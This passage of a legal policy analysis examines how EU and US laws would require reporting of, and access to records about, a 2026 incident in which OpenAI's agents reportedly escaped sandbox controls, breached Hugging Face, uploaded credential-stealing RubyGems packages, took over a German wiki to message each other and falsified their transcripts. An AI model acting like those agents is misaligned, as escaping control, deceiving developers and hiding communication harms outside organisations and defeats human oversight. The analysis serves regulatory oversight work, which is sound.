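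| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Nothing public points to a serious enough one |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful, because "property" seems to mean physical objects |

OpenAI may therefore have had nothing to report under the Act's own wording. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models add a category, "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, includes a similar trigger. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the part of the Code on safety and security. Meta did not, so it has to show its compliance another way.

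Herbosch argues that the added words extend to attacks by a model, although one could read them as covering only attacks on a model, such as the theft of its weights. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, which implies that the model may be the attacker, and the Code lists hacking by a model as a risk that signatories must manage. He also points to the duty's purpose, which is to tell the AI Office about dangers it cannot see for itself.

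His reading seems the better one, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A company facing a fine could fairly object that the Commission had stretched a definition that legislators chose not to change. It could also dispute whether the incident was "serious". Herbosch suggests judging seriousness by how many agents took part, whether they got past controls meant to isolate them, and whether they falsified their own transcripts, but developers need not adopt these criteria. The Commission has drafted more detailed guidance on serious incidents, but according to the law firm Freshfields, it applies only to high-risk AI systems under Article 73.

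### Models that have not reached the market

The Act generally applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had not been released. Agents reached the internet again on July 8, OpenAI released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Whether the incident involved a marketed model therefore depends on whether one counts the incident as starting on July 8 or July 11.

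Herbosch thinks Sol's part in the incident could bring the whole event within the Act, because an incident can result "directly or indirectly" from a model. A report that left out the internal model would hardly contain the relevant information. Some lawyers go further and argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even if enforcement has to wait until launch.

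The Commission also reads the Act broadly. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts disagree and read the Act as covering only models already on sale. If they are right, the duty would not cover an escape that involves only unreleased models, which are often a developer's most capable.

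### RubyGems and the German wiki

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but did not report an earlier one. In May 2026, its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language. Herbosch writes that some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. Ruby Central, which runs the registry, suspended new registrations for four days from May 12 and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*.

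The public learned who was responsible only in September, when independent security researchers published their findings. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit.

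Under either account, OpenAI could have decided not to report. If OpenAI is right about what the agents were trying to do, the incident still disrupted an outside organisation's service for four days, but it is easier to call minor. The models were also still in testing, which again raises the question of scope. Or OpenAI may not have known in May what its agents had done. Euractiv thinks the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since the only incident it clearly reported was the worst of those known. The AI Office would need OpenAI's internal records from May to tell which explanation is right.

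Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident. Its agents took over a disused German-language wiki, a website that its users can edit, and exchanged messages there for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported this either. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report had arrived but refused to say when OpenAI sent it. The takeover happened in the spring, so a report filed in September would be hard to reconcile with a duty to act without undue delay. TNW also points out that outside researchers found the wiki, and that a reporting duty does little when the developer fails to notice the event.

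Herbosch also mentions the June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach.

### What the reports have to contain

The state laws require developers to report very little about a qualifying event. In California, a developer's report to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must include four items, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but does not have to.

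OpenAI's public announcement of July 21 would have covered most of that list, and SB 53 would not have required the company to add the alerts of June 27 and July 5. LawAI notes that the statute does not authorise Cal OES to require a follow-up report or a technical investigation.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items, and amended reports are optional in New York too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original RAISE Act would have given the state attorney general a real, if narrow, right of access. Developers would have published a redacted version of their safety protocols, and the attorney general could have read the full text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version follows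 California's and sends reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can make rules, so it may be able to ask for fuller reports later.

The EU Code requires much more. A signatory must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, include related patterns from its monitoring of the model, and set out what it has done or recommends doing. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI would probably have had to cover the June and July alerts in its report, because it is hard to explain the chain of events without them. But the AI Office sees the original records only if it asks for them.

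| Law and status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Contents | Power to demand more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Any of the four categories of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Four short items | None for Cal OES |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same categories | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Same four items | The new office can make rules |
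| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Same categories | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Similar to California | Officials may ask to see the yearly audit report, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice, in force | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Chain of events, root cause, patterns, corrective measures, updates | Articles 91 and 92 |
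| Federal FRONTIER bill, proposed | Access to weights, deception, loss of control, or a category that requires harm | 72 hours | Date, reasons, internal use; later rules may add more | None |

The public will see less than the authorities do. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. New York's first equivalent report is due a year later.

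### Summaries of risks from internal use

State laws also require some information even when nothing has gone wrong. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York requires a similar summary.

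This is the closest any state law comes to covering the circumstances of the Hugging Face breach, in which a company ran an unreleased model in-house with its safeguards lowered. But the duty covers only the assessments the developer chooses to make, so, as LawAI points out, a company can limit what the state learns by examining its internal risks less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena had warned of the same incentive and want the law to set minimum requirements for the assessments.

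### What the AI Office can demand

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU has an AI law that gives the regulator substantial power to ask for more. Article 53 of the Act requires a provider to keep technical documentation on each model, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of evaluations, and to supply this documentation to the AI Office on request. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe adversarial testing. Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a safety framework and, before a model goes on the EU market, a report on why its risks are acceptable. A model that a company only uses internally may therefore never have such a report.

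Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. The Commission has to state the purpose of the request, specify the information and set a deadline. "Additional information" is broad enough to include the June 27 ticket or the minutes of a safety committee, subject to legal privilege, as long as the Commission can connect them to a duty in the Act.

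Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the answers to its requests for information under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts. An evaluation is good evidence of what a model can do today, but it cannot show what the model did in a test run last July or what staff knew about it, so the AI Office still depends on requests for records to learn the history of an incident. Neither article provides for a search of the company's premises.

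The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said the main subjects were the companies' safety measures, their use of outside experts to test their models, and their monitoring of models already on the market. All the companies had answered by early November, and the Commission was still analysing their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

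On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

These are basic questions for a regulator to be asking more than three months after the Hugging Face breach. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen admitted to Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and that it had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

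Judging by press descriptions, a company could answer the November questions without handing over any logs or tickets. The Commission could demand more. It can make a simple request or a request by formal decision, though Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the form of its letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public. Virkkunen said that opening an investigation was also possible. An open letter from three civil society groups and several researchers, summarised by Uuk, urged EU leaders to support the whole sequence of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

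### Subpoenas under older laws

In the United States, officials who wanted existing documents turned to consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter, who said the agency sought marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents on the incidents. The same person said the agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

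The request for marketing materials fits the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. The agency has a stronger case if a company advertised a level of safety that its internal records contradict. It would have a harder time claiming authority over a sandbox escape that affected no customer and contradicted no public promise.

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened the investigation that led to his subpoena and lawsuit, Duball reported. No state reporting duty had made public the allegation of more than 80 losses of control, which the courts may or may not uphold. Bonta made it public using general powers that predate frontier AI.

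A coalition of attorneys general from Republican-led states was also examining the breach, according to a September article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which was relaying a report by Politico. On October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That lawsuit concerns a product on sale and is separate from the investigations into escaped agents.

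Officials can use these powers to obtain documents that a company wrote for itself, which no reporting duty in the state AI laws covers. The powers have drawbacks as a way of supervising an industry, because an official must first suspect a violation, the company can contest the scope of the demand, and the results may stay confidential until somebody sues. Most of the FTC's and California's demands came about three months after the breach.

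In early October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to notify the government of incidents immediately and fix the problem. This might give the government faster warnings, but not the underlying records.

### The federal FRONTIER bill

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

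Its definition is wider than the states'. Three of the four categories require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to produce deception, and loss of control of a model. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control, and the compromise that responders found on July 5 might have too. The bill would be clearer if it defined "loss of control", because a developer could argue that a model still inside the company's network has not escaped control.

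The bill is weaker on what happens after an incident. Developers would have to report only the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, with any further requirements left to later regulations. As introduced, the bill includes no subpoena power or right to demand documents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which no US official can do under the state laws, but would have to base that finding largely on information developers had chosen to provide. The largest developers, perhaps five companies, would also have to hire outside verification organisations with a duty to alert the department.

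The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would keep their general laws, so an attorney general could presumably still issue the kind of subpoena Bonta used. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's proposed amendments

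California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency, working with Cal OES, to recommend changes to existing law. According to LawAI, one aim is a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. The order cannot change SB 53, so any amendment still needs the legislature.

LawAI has sent in the most detailed public answer, or at least published one. Its main proposals are:

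- Make certain events reportable whether or not harm follows, including theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack by a model.
- Apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training, whatever computing power they used.
- Add near misses, and any other incident that the developer itself considers material to public safety, public health or national security.
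- Replace the internal-use summaries with quarterly risk reports on every category of catastrophic risk, and require an update within 24 hours if a risk rises well above the level last reported.
- Let Cal OES compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish what it finds.

The rationale for the first proposal is that anyone can check whether a model got around a control, whereas lawyers can argue for months about what counts as materially increased risk. LawAI would pair the new definition with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since otherwise a company could avoid reporting them by not looking. The catch-all for near misses depends on the developer's opinion, but LawAI argues that this creates less uncertainty because the company only has to act on what it already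 believes. That is true of an honest company, but getting reports from one that would rather not know about incidents would depend mostly on the objective categories and the detection duty.

OpenAI's responders found the administrator-level compromise on July 5, when no outside company had yet been breached. Under the current SB 53, OpenAI almost certainly had nothing to report. Under LawAI's definition, it would have had to report that its models had circumvented its controls. But California's existing 15-day deadline would have allowed that report to arrive as late as July 20, a week after the agents had left Hugging Face's systems. A 72-hour deadline would have required it by July 8, three days before the agents got into those systems. LawAI's list does not change the 15-day deadline, although its 24-hour update might have applied. Even an early report would have helped only if someone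 at Cal OES had understood it and warned others. LawAI does propose confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness.

If a wider definition made every escape from a sandbox reportable, a state emergency office with few AI specialists could receive a great many reports about events that turn out to be trivial. Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the burden by requiring a short notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem, or when officials ask for one. For the EU, Herbosch suggests that the AI Office could encourage reporting by treating providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The number of reports would also be hard to interpret, since a developer's reports might fall because its models had stopped trying to escape or because they had become better at escaping unnoticed.

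Of the proposals, the power to compel records would most change what officials can see, and it has the least precedent in AI law. The federal government's experience with cybersecurity is a reason to put such a power in a statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks, existed under an executive order and could not issue subpoenas. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 during an investigation. LawAI's proposal would give Cal OES a firmer legal basis, but it does not define "records", so it might not cover a chronology kept in the lawyers' files.

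## Defining a record by its content instead of its holder

A law that gives officials access to AI developers' records could define a "record" by what it is about, regardless of who made or holds it or what it is called. Lawmakers could instead list the documents covered, such as the safety team's incident reports and the final report on each evaluation. Companies would know exactly what such a list covered, but it might leave out the document with the fullest account of an event, which a content-based definition would include.

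US law has used roughly this kind of definition for decades, for chemicals, workplaces, cars and medical devices. Companies have kept safety records from outsiders in five ways: through lawyers, risk grading, communications and outsourcing, and by not writing things down. None of the four definitions prevents all five, and their gaps differ.

### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collect what companies know about the chemicals they make. Several of the agency's powers depend on the term "health and safety study", which the U.S. Code defines as "any study of any effect" of a chemical or mixture on health, the environment or both.

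"Any effect" sets no minimum level of harm, so a study of a mild rash counts, and so does one that finds no harm. "Any study" includes work done by anyone, whether or not the company accepted the results. "Study" is the word most open to argument, since a company could call a factory doctor's notes on three sick workers observations rather than a study. EPA therefore tells companies in its regulations to read the term broadly, so data that bear on a chemical's effects count even if they did not come from a formal study.

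The definition also includes "underlying information", such as the laboratory results behind a report. Congress changed this phrase from "underlying data" in 2016. It made the same change elsewhere in the Act, so it may not have had this definition particularly in mind, but the new wording makes it harder to exclude a researcher's notes by arguing that they are not data.

The definition does not impose any duties by itself. Section 8(d) of the Act lets EPA name a chemical in a rule, and companies must then send EPA lists and copies of their health and safety studies. The duty covers studies a company conducted, studies others conducted for it, and studies it knows about or could reasonably find. Companies list unfinished studies first and send copies when they are finished. Section 8(e) separately requires companies to tell EPA immediately about information that points to a substantial risk.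 EPA's penalty case against DuPont centred on this second duty.

Under section 14, EPA normally has to protect a company's business secrets from public release, but this protection does not cover health and safety studies of chemicals that are already on the market or that the company had to test or notify EPA about. EPA still may not release information from these studies that would reveal how the company makes the chemical or the proportions of a mixture. When OpenAI limited what METR could quote, it cited only intellectual property in general. Under a rule like section 14, it would probably have had to explain how a particular excerpt revealed the way it builds its models.

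The chemical rules deal fairly well with three of the routes. A study of an effect counts even if the effect is graded as minor, a summary does not replace the underlying information, and hiring a laboratory does not remove the duty. The rules are less effective when lawyers commission a study. The study still counts, but the definition does not mention privilege, so a company could still claim privilege over it.

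The definition does not help when nobody wrote anything down or when, as with the tobacco companies, lawyers stopped the research before it began. The U.S. Code gives EPA a partial remedy by letting it require companies to test a chemical that may pose an unreasonable risk when too little information exists to judge the risk.

### Workplaces

Since 1980 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, has given workers the right to see records of their exposure to toxic substances and to physical hazards such as noise and radiation. OSHA's current rule, *Access to employee exposure and medical records*, defines a record as any item or grouping of information "regardless of the form or process by which it is maintained". It applies to any employer that "makes, maintains, contracts for, or has access to" such records, so an employer cannot refuse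 a request on the grounds that a consultant took the measurements and kept the file.

The rule also covers records that no other safety standard required. A company that measures solvent fumes on its own initiative has to show its workers the results. This is a useful precedent for AI, where developers choose most of their own tests. Records of near misses can also count, because the rule defines exposure to include potential ("accidental or possible") exposure. Measurements from a leak in a room that workers had just left could therefore be exposure records.

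Workers can also ask for analyses, meaning any compilation of data or statistical study that draws at least partly on individual workers' records. An analysis counts once someone has reported it to the employer, or once the person responsible has stopped working on it. Of the four regimes, this one handles drafts most neatly, because researchers can finish their work before they have to share it, but a company cannot hide an unwelcome study by abandoning it as a draft. The company could still delay access indefinitely by keeping someone working on the study, as long as nobody reported the results.

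An exposure record includes the sampling methods, calculations and other background data that a reader needs to interpret the results. If no measurements or safety data sheets exist, the rule counts weaker evidence as an exposure record, such as a chemical inventory or any other record that shows what substance the employer used, where and when. An employer that never measured the fumes therefore cannot simply answer that it has no records. Workers can also obtain exposure measurements for colleagues in similar jobs.

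The definition of a medical record excludes records "created solely in preparation for litigation" that are also privileged from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents. Because of the word "solely", medical notes that a company wanted both for its lawyers and for treating the worker would not fall under this exception. Exposure records and analyses have no such exception, though the rule does not specify what happens if a company claims privilege over them under general law.

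Employers have 15 working days to provide access. If they cannot, they must explain the delay within that time and give the earliest date when the record will be available. They may ask a worker only for details that the worker should readily know and that help find the record, such as where and when they worked. The FTC, by comparison, needed more than 50 pages to describe what it wanted from OpenAI and Anthropic.

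An employer's doctor may recommend that a worker accept a summary in place of medical records, but the worker can refuse. The employer can delete certain trade secrets if it tells the person asking that it has deleted something. These provisions make outsourcing and approved summaries poor ways to withhold a record. An employer also can't withhold a measurement by grading the risk as low, because a measurement counts as a record whether or not it exceeds a safety limit. Employers can still withhold some information on legal grounds, and they can limit what workers learn by measuring very little.

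### Cars

Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in 2000, after deaths in crashes involving Firestone tyres, so that the car-safety regulator, NHTSA, would learn of possible defects earlier. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) set out the reporting duties, now Part 579 of the federal transport regulations. The information manufacturers must report includes "field reports".

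A field report is a written or electronic communication to the manufacturer about a failure, malfunction or other performance problem in a vehicle or part. It must come from the manufacturer's employees or representatives, a dealer or authorised repair shop, or a known fleet operator such as a rental company. It counts as a field report "regardless of whether verified or assessed to be lacking in merit".

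That last phrase is the best defence against risk grading in any of the four regimes. GM staff classified the Cobalt's stalling as a matter of customer convenience, but a written report of a stall in a customer's car still counted as a report of a performance problem, regardless of how serious GM considered it.

However, the definition covers only vehicles that have left the manufacturer's direct control. The Cobalt that stalled on a GM test track in 2004 was still under GM's direct control, so a written account of the stall was probably not a field report, even though the stall was one of the earliest signs of the fault. An AI law with a similar limit would exclude tests of unreleased models, including the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

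The definition excludes any document that attorney-client privilege or work-product protection covers. A privileged document is therefore not a field report, and the company does not have to count it or reveal that it exists. In a lawsuit, the company would normally have to list the same document on a privilege log. Drafters who want to protect privilege can instead keep the definition broad and exempt privileged documents from the duty to disclose, so that companies still have to account for what they withhold.

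Forwarding a dealer's ordinary email to a lawyer does not make it privileged, but an analysis that an engineer writes at a lawyer's request might be privileged and so never counted. The definition also misses phone calls, because it covers only written records. It misses results that an outside laboratory keeps and does not send to the manufacturer, too.

Even a report that clearly qualifies may reach NHTSA only as part of a total. NHTSA says manufacturers submit details of death and injury claims, totals of complaints and field reports, and copies of non-dealer field reports. According to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*, the totals are due every quarter. A total can show that something is wrong with a type of part, but it leaves out what the mechanic saw, so it has much the same weakness as an approved summary.

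In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to evaluate this data and suggest improvements. NHTSA's review includes a sample template for a "Safety Evaluations List", apparently covering the safety questions that manufacturers have investigated on their own. NHTSA might have learned from such a list that GM had been studying stalls long before it recalled the cars, assuming GM had classed those studies as safety evaluations.

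### Medical devices

On February 2, 2026, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced most of the agency's own quality rules for medical devices with a reference to ISO 13485, an international standard that many other regulators already used. The definition of a complaint is now in that standard. This is awkward for outsiders who need to rely on the definition, because they have to buy a copy from the standards body or find one elsewhere, for instance at FDA, which keeps one for inspection.

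ISO 13485 defines a complaint as a written, electronic or oral communication alleging a deficiency in a device that has left the organisation's control. The deficiency may concern the device's identity, quality, durability, reliability, usability, safety or performance, or a service that affects how the device performs. FDA's old definition was very similar, but it did not mention usability or services, and it included effectiveness, which the ISO definition omits. That omission probably matters little, because eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the government's online text of the current rules, treats the standard's "safety and performance" as meaning "safety and effectiveness".

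Under this definition, anyone can complain, an allegation is enough, and a phone call counts. The manufacturer must keep records of how it reviewed, evaluated and investigated any complaint about a possible failure to meet specifications. For complaints that it investigates or has to report to FDA, it must also record details such as the date, the nature of the complaint and any correction. Because phone calls count, a company has to create a record of something it has only heard, which does more than the other three definitions to prevent people from leaving bad news unrecorded.

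The rule also lets a company decline to investigate a complaint if it has already investigated a similar one, but the company must record its justification. The old rule also required the name of the person who decided not to investigate. A drafter might well want to restore that requirement, because it gives an outsider someone to question.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a "formally designated unit" to handle complaints. If the unit was at a different site from the factory, its investigated complaints and investigation records had to be reasonably accessible to the factory, and if it was abroad, they had to be reasonably accessible in the United States too. The current text in the eCFR has neither provision. Removing them probably made little practical difference, because ISO 13485 still requires companies to be able to retrieve their records, and the Federal Food, Drug,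 and Cosmetic Act still requires whoever has custody of required device records to let FDA inspectors see and copy them. An AI law has no such older statute behind it, so it would need to say explicitly that it covers files held by a contractor such as Irregular or at an overseas office.

Manufacturers may mark a record as confidential, which helps FDA decide whether it can release the record to the public but does not keep FDA from reading it. The device rules therefore leave little room for outsourcing or for reducing a complaint to a summary. A company can still grade risk at the start, because it decides whether feedback alleges a deficiency, and a call-centre worker could log a complaint as a request for training. The definition does not address privilege. Like the car rule, it excludes faults that the company finds before release, which fall under separate requirements for design records.

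### What a drafter has to decide

These definitions differ on seven variables, along with their treatment of lawyers' files.

| Variable | Chemicals | Workplaces | Cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Any effect on health or the environment | Workers' exposure to hazards, and their health | A performance problem in a vehicle outside the maker's control | An alleged deficiency in a device outside the maker's control |
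| Form | Any study, read broadly | Any form | Written or electronic | Written, electronic or oral |
| Author | Anyone | Anyone; health staff for medical records | Employees, representatives, dealers, repair shops, fleets | Anyone |
| Holder | Anyone; the reporting duty covers studies done for the company or known to it | An employer that makes, maintains, contracts for or has access to the record | The manufacturer must have received it | The manufacturer; inspectors can also go to whoever has custody |
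| Stage | Unfinished studies go on a list | An analysis counts once reported or no longer in progress | No distinction | Counts on receipt |
| Underlying data | Included | Included for exposure records | Not mentioned | Records of the investigation |
| Verification | Not required | Not required | Expressly irrelevant | An allegation is enough |
| Lawyers' files | Not mentioned | Excludes privileged medical records made solely for litigation | Excludes all privileged documents | Not mentioned |

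A definition that doesn't specify who wrote or holds a record usually covers more. The car rule, by contrast, lists the people whose reports count, so it may miss reports by anyone else. Failing to specify a record's stage or verification is riskier, because a company can argue that an abandoned draft was never a study, or that a result it rejected was never a result. A drafter should therefore state whether unfinished work and unverified results count.

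The definition's subject matter needs the most thought. The car and device definitions apply only once the product has left the company, which makes sense when customers are the people at risk. In the Hugging Face case, the danger came from a developer's internal test, so an AI definition should apply from the start of training.

### The chemical definition applied to AI

The chemical definition is the easiest to adapt, since an evaluation is already a kind of study. A close translation would be:

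> "Evaluation record" means any study or test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, including underlying information.

"AI model" here means a model of any size, released or not, so the definition would cover the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. "Underlying information" would include transcripts, system logs, the settings of each run and the code that scores the answers. Readers need the scoring code to judge whether a pass was meaningful. The definition would also cover safety tests run by a product team or an outside firm, even if nobody called them safety tests.

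### A failed run that an engineer dismisses

Suppose a developer plans to run a test 200 times to check whether a model will stay inside its sandbox. One run stops with an error message and no score. The engineer concludes that the test software has crashed, writes "software fault, rerun" in the ticket and starts the run again. The model passes, and the final report gives 200 passes out of 200. But the log of the stopped run shows attempts to open outside connections in the minute before it stopped.

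The engineer may well be right, since test software often fails and may have made those connections itself. Alternatively, the model may have broken the software while trying to get out. OpenAI's responders had to make a similar judgment about the June 27 alert.

A law that covered only final evaluation reports would give an outsider only the 200 passes. The translated chemical definition is better but leaves room for dispute. The developer could argue that a run with no score tested nothing, and that its log does not underlie the final report because nobody used it to write the report. An outsider would answer that the log shows how the model behaved. It would not be obvious who should win, and the developer would have the only copy of the log during the dispute.

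The other three regimes have wording that helps. The car rule includes reports that the company has judged to lack merit, the workplace rule includes analyses that nobody is working on any more, and the device rule requires a reason when a company decides not to investigate again. With these additions, the definition becomes:

> "Evaluation record" means information in any form, whoever made or holds it, about what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It includes underlying information, unfinished or abandoned tests, results that anyone has judged invalid or unimportant, and the reasons for that judgment.

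The log, the ticket and the rerun all now count as records. Another engineer could repeat the stopped run with the same settings to see whether the software crashes again, which would often show whether the original engineer was right. If so, the developer has lost very little.

The revised wording also no longer requires a study or test, so it covers more than evaluations in the strict sense. A lawyer's chronology of the June 27 alert would be an evaluation record because it describes how the models behaved. The developer could still claim privilege over it, but could not say it had no such record.

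### The problem of trivial material

The main objection to such wording is that it covers a huge amount of trivial material. Even for a single incident, METR had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. A developer that tests its models every day produces far more material, and most of its failed runs are probably unimportant. Collecting and checking all of this costs money, and a regulator that receives everything may miss the important records. Engineers may also write less if they expect outsiders to read their tickets.

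One answer is a materiality threshold, which limits a duty to information important enough to affect a judgment about safety. But if the definition itself covers only material records, the engineer's dismissal puts the failed run outside the law, and developers can still exclude records by grading their risk as low. The state AI laws already have this weakness, because the developer is the first to apply their test of "materially increased catastrophic risk". TSCA keeps the threshold out of the definition. Companies must volunteer information only if it points to a substantial risk, but EPA can require them to submit studies of a listed chemical regardless of the findings. An AI law could likewise apply a threshold to what developers must send unprompted, but not to what officials can request.

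Requests by category limit how many records a developer must produce. Under the workplace rule, a union that seeks exposure records without the worker's consent must describe them "with reasonable particularity" and explain the health need. In the example, a regulator could ask for records of every sandbox test run on one model in June that ended without a score, along with the tickets that closed those runs. The developer would have to produce one log and one ticket. Officials who do not know what tests exist could first ask for a list, as EPA does with unfinished studies, and then request copies of the records they need.

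The device rule on similar complaints would save more work. If a known bug stops 400 runs, the developer could investigate it once and briefly record why it attributes the other stoppages to the same bug. That note would also limit the harm if engineers wrote more guardedly, because they would still have to give a reason for each group of runs they discarded.

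## Legal privilege and its limits

Even under a content-based definition, a developer could withhold a record by claiming legal privilege. In American law, privilege protects what people tell their lawyers and what they prepare for lawsuits, but not the facts of the incident. Courts disagree about whether it covers investigation reports that serve both the company's lawyers and its engineers, which are usually the documents outsiders want most.

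### Communications and facts

In January 1976 accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, an American drug company, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel sent managers abroad a questionnaire about such payments, and he and outside lawyers interviewed those managers and some 33 other employees. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, then demanded the completed questionnaires and the interview notes. Upjohn refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court largely upheld its refusal in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981).

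A lower court had limited attorney-client privilege to senior staff who could act on a lawyer's advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the information that the lawyer needs. An on-call engineer's message to an AI developer's lawyer can therefore be privileged, just as the chief executive's can.

The engineer does not have to reveal what she told the lawyer about an alert. But if an investigator with legal authority asks her what the alert showed, she cannot refuse on the grounds that she has already told the lawyer. The Court quoted an earlier ruling that "a party cannot conceal a fact merely by revealing it to his lawyer". The IRS was free to question Upjohn's employees itself, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. The Court accepted that using the lawyers' notes would have been more convenient for the IRS, but did not think convenience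 justified overriding the privilege.

Some litigants read too much into this distinction. In 2025 a former deputy sheriff in Colorado relied on it to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) treats this as a misreading. A lawyer's notes do not lose their protection just because they contain facts. An outsider has to get the facts from someone who knows them, or from a record that the company made for reasons other than getting legal advice. Sending a copy of an existing log to a lawyer does not make the log privileged.

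### What each protection requires

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set out the usual definition of attorney-client privilege in a 2014 case about a defence contractor. The privilege has four elements:

- There is a communication, as opposed to an event or an existing document.
- It is between a client and a lawyer, or people acting for them.
- They made it in confidence and have kept it confidential.
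- Its purpose was to get or give legal advice.

If all four are present, the other side cannot obtain the communication, however badly it needs it, unless the company has waived the privilege or an exception applies.

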